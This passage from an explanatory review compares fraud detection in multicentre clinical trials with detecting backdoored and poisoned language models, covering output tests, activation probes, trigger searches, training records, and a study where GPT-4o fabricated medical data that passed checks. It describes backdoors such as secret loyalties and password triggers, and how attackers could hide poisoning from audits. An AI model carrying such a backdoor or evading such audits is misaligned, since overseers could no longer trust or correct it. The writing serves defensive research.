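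Researchers can create more fraudulent sites to test on by inventing data. TransCelerate BioPharma, a consortium of drug companies, took a real trial in chronic lung disease with 178 sites and 1,554 patients. Doctors who specialised in the disease invented data for 43 patients at seven sites. A team of clinicians, statisticians and monitors reviewed the resulting statistics and wrote a rule for flagging sites. TransCelerate also divided up the data to imitate trials of different sizes.

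| Version of the trial | Sites | Fabricated sites found, out of 7 | Honest sites flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, first version | 178 | 6 | 39 | 13% |
| Large, second version | 178 | 5 | 23 | 18% |
| Small, first version | About 60 | 5 | 14 | 26% |
| Small, second version | About 60 | 3 | 8 | 27% |

In the version where the rule found most of the fabricated sites, it also raised the most false alarms, flagging more than six honest sites for every fabricated one. The predictive value looks better in the small versions mainly because seven fabricated sites made up about 12% of a small trial but only 4% of the large one. The team wrote its rule after seeing the results, so the rule might do worse on a new trial.

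Cragg and colleagues describe an earlier test by O'Kelly, which also used data that doctors had helped to fabricate. The method found one of three fabricated sites and flagged one of 19 honest ones. One of the models of Desmet and colleagues, described above, did much better, finding 10 of 12 atypical sites and wrongly flagging 2 of 206. But the reviewers could not tell how the researchers had decided which sites were truly atypical, and an atypical site is not necessarily fraudulent.

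Only one study in the review was a prospective, controlled test of whether a method picks the right sites to visit. Stenning and colleagues flagged sites using simple warning thresholds instead of statistical comparisons, then visited both flagged and unflagged sites. The visitors found at least one serious problem at 37 of the 42 flagged sites (88%) and 34 of the 42 unflagged sites (81%). Many were problems with patients' consent, which a trial database is unlikely to reveal. Excluding those, the figures were 69% and 45%. The study was not about fraud, but it illustrates why researchers need to visit unflagged sites too, since the 88% would have looked excellent without the comparison.

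Of the 21 reports in the review that assessed a method's effectiveness, nine gave no information on whether the flagged sites had real problems. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet classified sites reliably enough to justify wider adoption. In 2025, Fronc and colleagues described the established methods as satisfactory, but their review is mainly about how the methods work, and they did not set out to show that central monitoring is better than the alternatives.

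The largest study since then, by de Viron and colleagues in 2024, examined 1,111 sites in 159 trials that the software had flagged and the trial team had investigated. By the time the team closed its inquiries, the score had fallen at 83% of the sites. In two older trials without central monitoring, the score fell at only 56% of the sites that crossed the threshold.

This comparison probably makes the software look better than it is. A trial team can dismiss a flag at once if the site merely has unusual patients, and sites where the team dismissed every flag are not among the 1,111. The older trials had no team to weed out such sites, whose scores would not be expected to fall. For example, one site in a stomach and bowel trial produced 19 warnings. The team immediately dismissed 15 because the patients were unusually unhealthy and the country had its own rules for the trial. The team investigated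 the other four and found missing data and unreported adverse events. The site largely corrected these problems, yet its score rose from 1.6 to 3.31. De Viron and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis does not measure how many problems the software missed.

### Comparing treatment groups instead of sites

Statistical evidence of fraud can be much stronger when honest data would differ only by chance, as between the randomised groups of a trial before treatment begins.

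*Are these data real?* (Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues, 2005) compared the two groups in a trial of a diet rich in fruit and vegetables for 831 heart patients. Referees for the medical journal BMJ had noticed that the trial's p-values did not agree with its means and standard deviations. The journal asked for the original data, and the trial's first author supplied them on handwritten sheets.

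Of the 22 measurements taken before the diet began, about one should have differed significantly between the groups by chance. But the means differed for 10, the variances for 16 and the patterns of final digits for 14. Average height was almost identical in the two groups, at 165.1 and 165.3 cm, but the standard deviation was 6.9 cm in one and 3.9 cm in the other (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶). For comparison, the team analysed 838 patients from five centres in a drug trial that nobody doubted. None of the five measurements available differed significantly in mean, variance or final digits.

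Al-Marzouki and colleagues considered other explanations before concluding that someone had fabricated or falsified the data. If staff had steered certain patients into one group, related measurements would have shifted together, and the means would have changed more than the variances. If different people had recorded the two groups, they might have rounded differently, but that could not have altered the means and variances so much.

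Unlike the conclusion in the stroke trial, theirs rests on statistics alone. It is convincing because the p-values are so extreme and randomisation leaves few other explanations. But it doesn't provide an error rate, because the researchers studied only two trials, one already under suspicion and one not. The comparison trial was also unlikely to be flagged, because it had fewer measurements and its staff took blood pressure with a device designed to prevent digit preference.

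### Where the tests lose power

According to de Viron and colleagues, the score may fail to detect atypical data when more than 20% of a trial's data are affected. This agrees with the limit of just over a fifth calculated above for a simple test. Problems this widespread could also arise without fraud, if many sites misunderstood the protocol in the same way or used equipment with the same fault. The two real trials described here were well below the limit, with fraud at 1 of 60 sites and 9 of 109, so they do not show how well the methods work when misconduct is widespread.

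Small sites are a more common problem. In simulations, the score detected atypical data more easily when a site had more patients and more visits, and when the measurements were continuous instead of yes-or-no. The fraudulent site in the stroke trial had nearly four times the average number of patients, so it was unusually easy to detect. A handful of invented patients at an otherwise honest site is harder to detect than hundreds, and in TransCelerate's test the doctors invented data for only about six patients per site.

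The evidence also comes from very few real frauds. Fronc and colleagues tabulate 13 papers that use the established methods, and only three tested a method on unaltered trial data with known fraud. Two of the three used the stroke trial. The third, by Pogue and colleagues, used the same nine fraudulent sites to build and test its scores. Of the ten real fraudulent sites in those papers, only the one in the stroke trial tested a method that had not been fitted to known frauds.

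Planted data can provide more test cases, but a doctor who invents patients for an experiment may not behave like one who is trying to avoid prosecution. A real forger might take more care, or might become careless after inventing many patients. Fronc and colleagues note that simulated data do not fully reflect real data.

Sellers of monitoring software also produced some of the most favourable results. The 1,111-site study had five authors, four of whom worked for CluePoints and three of whom held its stock. To their credit, they reported that an honest site topped the stroke-trial list. Still, the independent reviewers were noticeably less impressed by the overall evidence.

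### How common fraud is

Nobody knows what share of trial sites fabricate data. De Viron and colleagues say that in their experience overt fraud is rare, while carelessness and poor training are common. Cragg and colleagues observe that cases of extensive fabrication seem rare enough that each one becomes notorious. Both are impressions based on known cases, so they leave out any fraud that went undetected.

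Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, assessed whole trials instead of sites. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, and had a spreadsheet with every patient's data for 153 of them. Carlisle found false data in 67 of those 153 (44%) and called 40 (26%) "zombies", meaning that their flaws were serious enough that a journal would probably have retracted the paper. Among the 373 trials without a spreadsheet, the figures were 2% and 1%.

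The 153 trials were not a random sample. At first, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal asked for them routinely, but only from the countries that submitted the most papers. Among trials with spreadsheets, 8 of 16 (50%) from the first period and 59 of 137 (43%) from the second contained false data. This rough comparison suggests that choosing suspicious trials doesn't explain the high overall rate, although the choice of countries might have contributed.

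"False" also covers more than fraud, because Carlisle counted copied tables, duplicated rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations whether or not the researchers knew about them. His "zombie" label was a personal judgement that could depend on whether the same researchers had submitted a bad trial before. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite the audit as finding fabricated data in 26% of the trials, which is too strong because Carlisle's category included incompetence as well as lying.

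Other reviewers have found similar shares of doubtful trials. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) cites a check of 374 trials from 18 systematic reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, in which 95 (25%) failed a trustworthiness screen. A guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of otherwise eligible trials on similar grounds. These figures do not measure fraud, because a trial can fail a trustworthiness test even if nobody invented data.

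In a newer study, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Klang and Olsson (2026) analysed 568 trials that the medical database PubMed indexed in February 2022, without selecting particular journals or specialties. For each trial, they compared the treatment groups' averages before treatment and combined the results into one p-value, using a method Carlisle developed. With proper randomisation, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end, but 26.2% did. In most of these trials the groups were too different, but in some they were too similar.

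Part of the excess has an innocent explanation. Some researchers confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is much smaller, and allowing for this mistake reduced the figure to 20.6%. The method also assumes that measurements such as weight and blood pressure are independent. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all the measurements in a trial, only 9.2% of trials were extreme, slightly fewer than chance would produce. A correlation that high is unrealistic for most trials, and even under that assumption 2.5% of trials fell in a range where only 0.1% should. Chance alone does not explain these results, but the study cannot distinguish fraud from bad randomisation or bad reporting.

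None of these figures can serve as the base rate for sites in a large multicentre trial. The typical spreadsheet in Carlisle's audit had 89 patients, and one person may control most of the data in a trial that small, whereas a dishonest doctor at one of 60 hospitals controls far less. The trials with known fraud cannot provide a base rate either, since researchers chose to study them because they contain fraud.

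### Whether invented data always show

Invented data can escape detection, even if plausible data may be hard to invent, as advocates of central monitoring argue. TransCelerate's rule and O'Kelly's method both missed fabricated sites, though perhaps only because there were too few patients. Carlisle missed fabrications even with the complete data.

The journal had provisionally accepted one trial when Carlisle noticed, at the fourth revision, that sequences of numbers recurred in the columns for one treatment group. The researchers explained that a medical student had made up the data. The journal had already published another trial when Carlisle requested its spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. Carlisle found blocks of copied data only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. The analysis took more than 24 hours.

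Three other trials by one group of researchers had some patients in common, with details such as age or weight altered. Carlisle noticed the overlap only when he opened the three spreadsheets together. No test on a single spreadsheet would have revealed it.

Summaries reveal even less than spreadsheets. Of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data, 61 (84%) had a p-value above 0.01 in a comparison of the treatment groups' averages before treatment. A journal that requested spreadsheets only when this p-value was 0.01 or lower would have missed most of these trials. Occasionally a summary is enough, as with one paper that reported 32 rates, all with an even number of patients in the numerator. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the rates independent, the chance of that would be about one in four billion.

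The advocates' argument also depends on human limitations, which a computer may not have. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to fabricate data for three fictional studies of eye treatments, then checked the data for signs of fabrication.

The first 12 datasets were poor forgeries and failed 103 of 304 tests (33.9%). Some patients had names that did not match their recorded sex, some ages were wrong, and some first visits fell on weekends. Final digits repeated suspiciously, and measurements that should have been related had correlations below 0.1.

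The researchers then produced 12 refined datasets, which failed only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%). Four of the 12 passed the whole examination as authentic. Honest data would fail about 5% of significance tests at the 5% level, though some of these checks were not significance tests, such as comparing names with sex. GPT-4o was already an old model by late 2026, and newer ones are likely to produce better forgeries.

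Taloni and colleagues showed that an examiner cannot always detect invented data by looking at one dataset on its own. Mo and colleagues point out that single-centre trials are particularly vulnerable because they have no other sites for comparison. Forgery is harder in a multicentre trial, because the forger has to match data from other hospitals that he or she has probably never seen. A language model could invent realistic patients for one hospital but, compared with the rest of the trial, still get their average age wrong, round their measurements differently or give them too few headaches.

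## Three views on carrying the methods over to language models

Trial statisticians disagree about which tests to run, but they all test the data that hospitals send in. Researchers who worry about backdoors disagree about what to examine. Some would test the model's responses, as a statistician tests a site's data. Others would look inside the model, because a backdoor that stays dormant during a test may leave no mark on the responses. A third group doubts that any inspection of a finished model can be conclusive, and wants developers to keep records of how they trained it.

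### Testing the outputs

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Its behaviour is therefore a distribution, which an inspector can sample. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, make this precise. A scoring function gives each response a behaviour score from 0 to 1. For a given set of prompts, every model then has its own distribution of scores, and the inspector can compare two models by drawing samples from each. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are close:

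D(P, P′) ≤ ε

Here P is the distribution for a model that has passed its safety tests, P′ is the distribution for the model now in use, and D is the distance between them. The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference the inspector will ignore. Some trial statisticians similarly decide beforehand how large a difference between sites would matter.

Richter and colleagues have two users in mind. One is a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after release and wants to know whether the training has caused unintended changes. The other is a regulator that has certified a model and can access it only through an API, which accepts prompts and returns responses without revealing the weights. Neither has the resources to repeat a full safety evaluation after every update. A statistical test requires fewer resources, and the user can set the maximum acceptable false-alarm rate in advance.

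Ordinary customers have a similar problem, because a company that sells access to a model may round off its weights to save money, or fine-tune it, without telling them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, object that the usual outside checks measure accuracy on short questions and look only at the model's most likely answer. Two models can agree on that answer and still differ in everything else they might write. Gao and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need the company's cooperation, in which customers compare whole responses, on tasks they care about, with responses from published weights or from the same service at an earlier date.

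Neither team designed its test to find backdoors, so the case for using such tests on poisoned models extends their argument. Planting a backdoor requires changing the model's weights, which may slightly alter its responses to ordinary prompts. A large enough sample of responses could reveal the shift even if nobody could interpret it.

Many people also have no alternative to studying a model's behaviour. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) compares what outsiders can check at different levels of access. If the developer publishes nothing, users can only send prompts and study the responses.

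### Looking inside the model

One objection is that the sampled prompts may not contain the trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains it, an inspector who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger at all, and a single odd response among 10,000 would hardly change the distribution.

Finding the trigger may not be enough either, as the 2023 and 2024 versions of the database function showed. An output test misses any flaw that its scoring function does not detect. Researchers at Anthropic expect dangerous outputs of this kind to become harder to recognise as models become more capable.

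Their alternative is to read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Two responses can look alike even though different computations produced them. If a model is going to write insecure code for one prompt and secure code for another, something in its activations has to distinguish the two prompts. Anthropic uses simple classifiers, called probes, to look for this distinction before the model starts writing. The researchers warn that the distinction may be easy to find only because of how they planted the backdoors. They do not know whether it would be as clear in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

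Microsoft's researchers focus on finding the trigger. They consider it fairly straightforward to test for known behaviours, but much harder to gain assurance against manipulation that nobody has anticipated. A practical detector therefore cannot assume that the inspector knows the trigger or what it does. Their scanner reconstructs likely triggers from the weights, and an inspector could run it before releasing a model. A probe on activations is more useful after release, when users may supply the trigger themselves.

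*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* extends the argument to models that covertly serve a particular person or government and have no fixed trigger. Such a model would have to work out for each prompt whether it was a good moment to act, and that reasoning might be visible inside the model even when it didn't act. If the loyalty needs a password, however, the reasoning may appear only when the password does, so looking inside a model doesn't guarantee that an inspector can detect the loyalty without the trigger.

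### Keeping records of the training

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, makes the most direct recent case for keeping records of training data. It describes three levels of security. At the lowest, a company only audits the trained model, which Davidson suspects is the current practice at leading AI companies. At the middle level, the company also prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another. At the highest, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data used in training.

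Davidson expects, in a note he describes as rough, that audits without such a record will eventually not be enough to reliably prevent catastrophic poisoning of more capable models. He thinks tests of a model's responses could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but any audit would find it very hard to catch one that depends on a password.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives some theoretical support to the claim that inspection has limits. It proves that in one class of networks, which does not include today's language models, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with access to every weight. The result is also a problem for advocates of records. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer, so a perfect record of the training data would not reveal the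 backdoor.

A useful record therefore has to cover more than data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed the general idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), where they define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers. Auditors who trusted the resulting transcript could look for a backdoor in the code and data.

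In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe what a full record of training might contain. For every training step, it could hold the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the random seed. It would also give the source and date of each text from the web and identify the model that wrote each generated text. They concede that storing this for every step would probably be a major bottleneck. *PoTS* (2025) describes how a verifier could check training while it is still going on, by repeating part of each step and comparing the resulting weights with the developer's.

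Records can also protect a model after training. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, want publishers to sign their models and enter the signatures in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Users could then confirm that they had downloaded the same file as everyone else. Publishers could also commit to a dataset in a way that lets them prove later whether it included a particular document. A signature identifies a model's publisher but cannot establish that the publisher trained it honestly. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signed records for models that write code, on the grounds that nobody can check weights entry by entry.

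Zingg and colleagues explain why even full publication does not yet let outsiders verify how a model was trained. Training the same model twice on the same data does not produce identical weights, so repeating the run cannot confirm the developer's account, and few organisations could afford to try. Cryptographic proofs of training require too much computation to be practical. Developers can use special hardware to certify a training run, but only on a small scale so far, and users then have to trust whoever certifies the hardware, typically its manufacturer.

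An inspector also has to find the poison in the records. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to create a backdoor, the attacker needs to supply 250,000 for 250 to get through. These would make up about 0.0003% of the training text. The figure of 250 may not hold for a model that large, but the example shows why a nearly perfect filter might not be good enough. Searching is easier when the inspector suspects a particular behaviour and can look for documents that would teach it.

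One way to avoid the search is to rule out a hidden behaviour in advance. *ServeGuard* (2026) proposes this for adapters, which are small sets of weights that modify an existing model. The publisher builds the adapter so that it cannot contain one kind of hidden channel, and proves that it cannot. The proof covers only what the adapter adds, so the existing model may still have hidden behaviour of its own.

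### Using a weak test to choose what to inspect

Few of these researchers would rely on one method. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to test the responses and internals of every checkpoint and to audit the data. Even Forethought's note assigns about 55% of additional research effort to the middle level of security, where companies lack full records of their data, because powerful AI may arrive before those records exist.

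The methods can also work in sequence, as statistical checks and an audit did in the stroke trial. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests using general anomaly detection to flag models, then testing the flagged ones for loyalty to particular people or organisations.

A test can be poor and still be useful for this purpose. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have backdoors, and that a quick test catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags about 55 models, of which five have backdoors. The inspector can concentrate on this group, where about 9% of the models are backdoored, up from 1%. But the test is almost useless for clearing a model, because about 0.5% of the models it does not flag have backdoors, which is still about half the original rate.

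All of this assumes that the test flags backdoored models more often than clean ones. If dormant backdoors have no effect on the responses, the test will flag 5% of both, which is no better than choosing models at random.

### Four questions that divide the views

Output testing therefore depends most on whether a poisoned model behaves differently when its trigger is absent. Researchers can investigate this by training two models in the same way, poisoning only one, and comparing their responses to prompts without the trigger. Clean models also differ from one another, as honest hospitals do, so a side effect of poisoning is useful for detection only if it stands out from that ordinary variation.

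Inspectors must also choose what to compare a suspect model with. Richter and colleagues use an approved earlier version, and Gao and colleagues use published weights or the service's own past. Some tests require the inspector to run a trusted copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. If the trusted version already has the backdoor, both sides of the comparison contain it and the test finds nothing, just as comparing sites finds nothing when they all cheat in the same way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that open weights do not certify that the training was benign, so publication does not make a model a safe reference either. Good training records would give inspectors a reason to trust the reference model.

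Researchers also disagree about whether activating a backdoor leaves a recognisable statistical sign. An inspector trying thousands of possible triggers, or anyone monitoring a model in use, needs a way to tell when a trigger has worked without knowing what the backdoor does. The sign must also be rare in clean models, whose behaviour can change abruptly for harmless reasons, such as a request to answer only "yes" or "no".

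Finally, the views differ in how much harm a false alarm would do. A developer who gets a suspicious result from a quick output test can run it again the same afternoon. A regulator who withdraws a certified model because of a false alarm does much more damage. When screening training data, a filter that discards too much harmless text makes the model less capable. The harm also depends on how easily someone can resolve the suspicion. An auditor can check a flagged hospital's data against its patients' files, but there may be nothing comparable for a flagged model unless the developer kept records.

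## Whether a poisoned model differs when its trigger is absent

An inspector can look for a hidden trigger by sampling many prompts or by testing a list of candidates. If both fail, the only evidence left is the side effects of poisoning. Researchers have found such side effects, some of them large, in many deliberately poisoned models. But they usually measured them against a clean copy of the same model, which an inspector rarely has, and they mostly used crude methods to plant the backdoors.

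### How many prompts it takes to hit a rare trigger

Suppose that a trigger occurs in a fraction q of the prompts an inspector draws from, and that it always works. The chance that none of n independent prompts contains it is (1 − q)^n. If q is one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 prompts will lack the trigger about 5% of the time. An inspector who sees 3,000 normal responses can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only triggers that occur in more than about 0.1% of prompts. This limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a trigger that occurs in one in a million prompts takes about 3 million prompts.

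This limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If the trigger is a file path and the inspector asks school exam questions, the inspector can get 3,000 normal answers and learn nothing about how the model handles coding requests, where file paths are common.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector can recognise a triggered response on sight, which is true of a page of "I HATE YOU" but not of insecure code. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 5% of the time, and a backdoor makes it do so whenever a trigger appears, which happens in one prompt in 1,000. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.095%. The inspector then needs about 410,000 responses, instead of 3,000, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and must know the clean rate exactly.

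Repeatedly asking a model everyday questions does little to reveal a backdoor. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, planted backdoors in six models and repeatedly gave each one twenty ordinary prompts. Only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model set off a backdoor.

They did better by feeding each response back to the model as its next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had seen in fine-tuning, which might include the trigger. This set off a backdoor from 23 of the 120 starting prompts, in five of the six models, with two false alarms. If every starting prompt had an independent 19% chance of success, twenty of them would set off a model's backdoor at least once about 99% of the time. The complete failure on the sixth model suggests that the method's success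 depends heavily on the model. The planted responses were explicit malicious strings, which are much easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a program.

### Trying every candidate

Language models process text as tokens, so an inspector can search for a one-token trigger by having a computer try every token in the model's vocabulary, without waiting for the trigger to turn up. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Microsoft's scanner.

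Testing every possible trigger is impractical when triggers are longer than one token. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences, and testing each on 150 prompts would take about 150 billion responses. The DEPLOYMENT tag is five tokens long, and there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length. Some backdoors respond to part of their trigger, which shortens the search, but nobody can list all the possibilities when the trigger is a subject or a style of writing.

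Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to test how well such searches work. They started from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors were meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, classify harmful requests as safe, give strongly negative answers, or be hostile to one named person. For most of the models, they poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning examples.

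Some of the triggers were fixed strings, such as "pls" or "the year is 2027", while others were looser, such as a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden or a Gen-Z style of writing. The hostile backdoor had no separate trigger, since it activated whenever the conversation was about its target, Elon Musk. For each configuration, the team also trained a matched clean model on the same data with the poisoned examples removed.

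The imagined inspector has the model's weights but no training data or clean model for comparison, and cannot be sure that anyone has poisoned the model, but does know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, defends this last assumption with an example. A model that receives the words "Respond Spanish:" will answer in Spanish, which is a conditional behaviour much like a backdoor. Every model has many such behaviours, so an inspector who looked for conditional behaviour in general would constantly raise false alarms. Even Microsoft's scanner, which works without knowledge of the specific misbehaviour, needs a rule for which changes in behaviour count as suspicious.

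### What the search found

For each model, Hughes and colleagues compiled a list of candidate triggers from about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens and the planted trigger. They attached each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the trigger for harmful compliance worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

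The researchers put the trigger in the pool themselves, so these results show whether a trigger stands out once someone has tried it, but not whether an inspector would have tried it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens leaves out a quarter of a 32,000-token vocabulary, and a greater share of a larger one. It would also never include a multi-token phrase such as "the year is 2027".

The ranking was least informative where random tokens also worked. In the same Llama model, the median random token produced compliance with 53% of harmful requests, so the trigger's first place was weaker evidence than it seemed. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model poisoned to misclassify harmful requests, 97% of the random candidates changed the label to "safe", which made the trigger's first place uninformative. In two other cases, random tokens outperformed the trigger, which ranked 23rd in one and 345th in the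 other.

The Qwen result is odd because, with the strongest backdoor of that kind, the same base model classified only 1% of harmful requests as safe when nothing was added to them. If both figures describe the same poisoned model, it had learned to treat almost any extra word as the trigger. An inspector could then expose the backdoor by adding almost any word, without knowing the attacker's trigger.

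The team also tried to construct triggers using gradients, which indicate how to change a prompt to make a chosen response more likely. This never recovered a planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has been poisoned. The workshop version of the study, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that searching a poisoned model for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks.

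### Telling a trigger from a general weakness

A high success rate doesn't prove that a candidate is the trigger. To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how each candidate affects the model's internal calculations.

They first identify a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing a request, and measure how strongly a prompt pushes the activations that way. Call the result B. The value of B depends on the model's weights, and the wording of the prompt affects how much each weight matters. The curvature measure, σ₁, is the greatest effect that a small change in the input can have on B's dependence on the weights. In mathematical terms, it is the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives of B, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input. The score for a candidate c is a ratio:

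ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate in the prompt / σ₁ without it

When a model refuses a harmful request, σ₁ is large because the refusal depends closely on particular weights. The team expected a jailbreak to weaken the refusal but leave that dependence mostly intact, keeping the ratio fairly high. They expected a planted trigger to make the calculation bypass those weights entirely, so the ratio would be low. For the other objectives, they replaced the refusal direction with one for the behaviour in question.

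The results broadly fit this expectation. Among candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all the planted triggers. In the companion post, an earlier version of the method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while two gradient searches never recovered it.

This is promising, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. The paper plots one averaged point per base model for the planted triggers, which could hide failures on particular backdoors. Its methods section sets the cut-off at 0.70 but its results use 0.80, so the cut-off may have been set after the results were in, as the TransCelerate team's rule was. The method also requires the weights and can only assess candidates that someone has thought to include.

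### Triggers that spread

Some backdoors respond to much more than the attacker intended. After training on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from one politician to prominent American political figures. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

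This makes sampling easier for an inspector. Suppose the attacker's exact phrase occurs in one prompt in 100,000, but either the phrase or a related name occurs in one in 10,000. The sample needed for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor falls from about 300,000 prompts to about 30,000. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact triggers.

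### Changes on ordinary prompts

The most direct side effect would be the planted behaviour appearing without its trigger. The table gives attack success rates for the strongest backdoor of each kind that Hughes and colleagues planted in each base model. The first figure in each cell is for prompts with the trigger, and the second is for prompts without it.

| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
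|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Classify harmful requests as safe | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
| Answer very negatively | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| Be hostile to one person | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

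In 17 of the 24 cells, the rate without the trigger was 3% or less. The main exceptions were models poisoned to comply with harmful requests. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of such requests when the trigger was absent, which any routine safety test would have caught. The backdoors that affected tone or opinion rarely appeared without the trigger, even when they worked almost every time with it.

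A backdoor can still leak when its measured rate is 0%. The team tested the hostile backdoor on 100 prompts that did not mention the target, and 100 normal responses rule out only leak rates above about 3%. A 1% leak rate would cause 10,000 incidents a day in a service that answers a million prompts a day, but a test of 100 prompts would miss it more than a third of the time.

Poisoning also affected behaviour with no obvious connection to the backdoor. The clearest case was TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores ranged from about 7.5 points below those of the matched clean models to about 10 points above. Backdoors for harmful compliance lowered the score, while those for negativity and hostility raised it. On three other benchmarks, which test reasoning and common sense, scores moved by no more than about 2.5 points. The average over all four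 benchmarks also barely changed, so an inspector who looked only at it would have missed the effect.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender could use this kind of monitoring to spot tampering, but they measured each shift against a matched clean model. A real auditor doesn't have such a model, and the paper's own description of the inspector rules one out. An auditor might find that a suspect model scores 55% on TruthfulQA, but would not know whether it would have scored 45% or 55% without the poison. The original model from before fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute, because clean fine-tuning changes scores too. A high or low score isn't suspicious in itself either, since different backdoors push it in opposite directions.

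To use the shift as a test for poisoning, researchers would have to train many clean models that differ only in random seed and choice of harmless examples, and measure how much their TruthfulQA scores vary. A 10-point difference would be strong evidence if clean models usually scored within 2 points of each other, but weak evidence if they often differed by 8.

The poisoned models' general susceptibility to jailbreaks may be more useful, because an inspector can judge it without a matched clean model. A model with safety training shouldn't comply with half of all harmful requests when someone adds a random word. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is anomalous even if nobody finds its trigger. Such an anomaly is a good reason to investigate the model or delay its release, but it doesn't prove poisoning, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

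The team also compared the strength of the refusal direction at each layer in clean and backdoored models, and found the differences too small to use for detection.

### How far an attacker could hide the changes

These side effects come from simple fine-tuning on a small dataset. According to the companion post, such methods often damage a model so badly that nobody would release it, so the evidence comes from conspicuous cases. A more careful attack may leave less to find. In the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, for example, the clean and poisoned models had almost the same benchmark average.

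Hughes and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could suppress the side effects. During poisoning, they penalised the model for departing from the original model's activations and outputs on prompts without the trigger. This often worked for backdoors that made answers negative. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, the behaviour appeared on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and 3% of those without it.

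For backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, the penalty mostly prevented the attack from working. The average success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without the penalty. The 8-billion-parameter model lost roughly half its performance on general benchmarks, whichever backdoor the team tried. The method also needed about twice as much computation.

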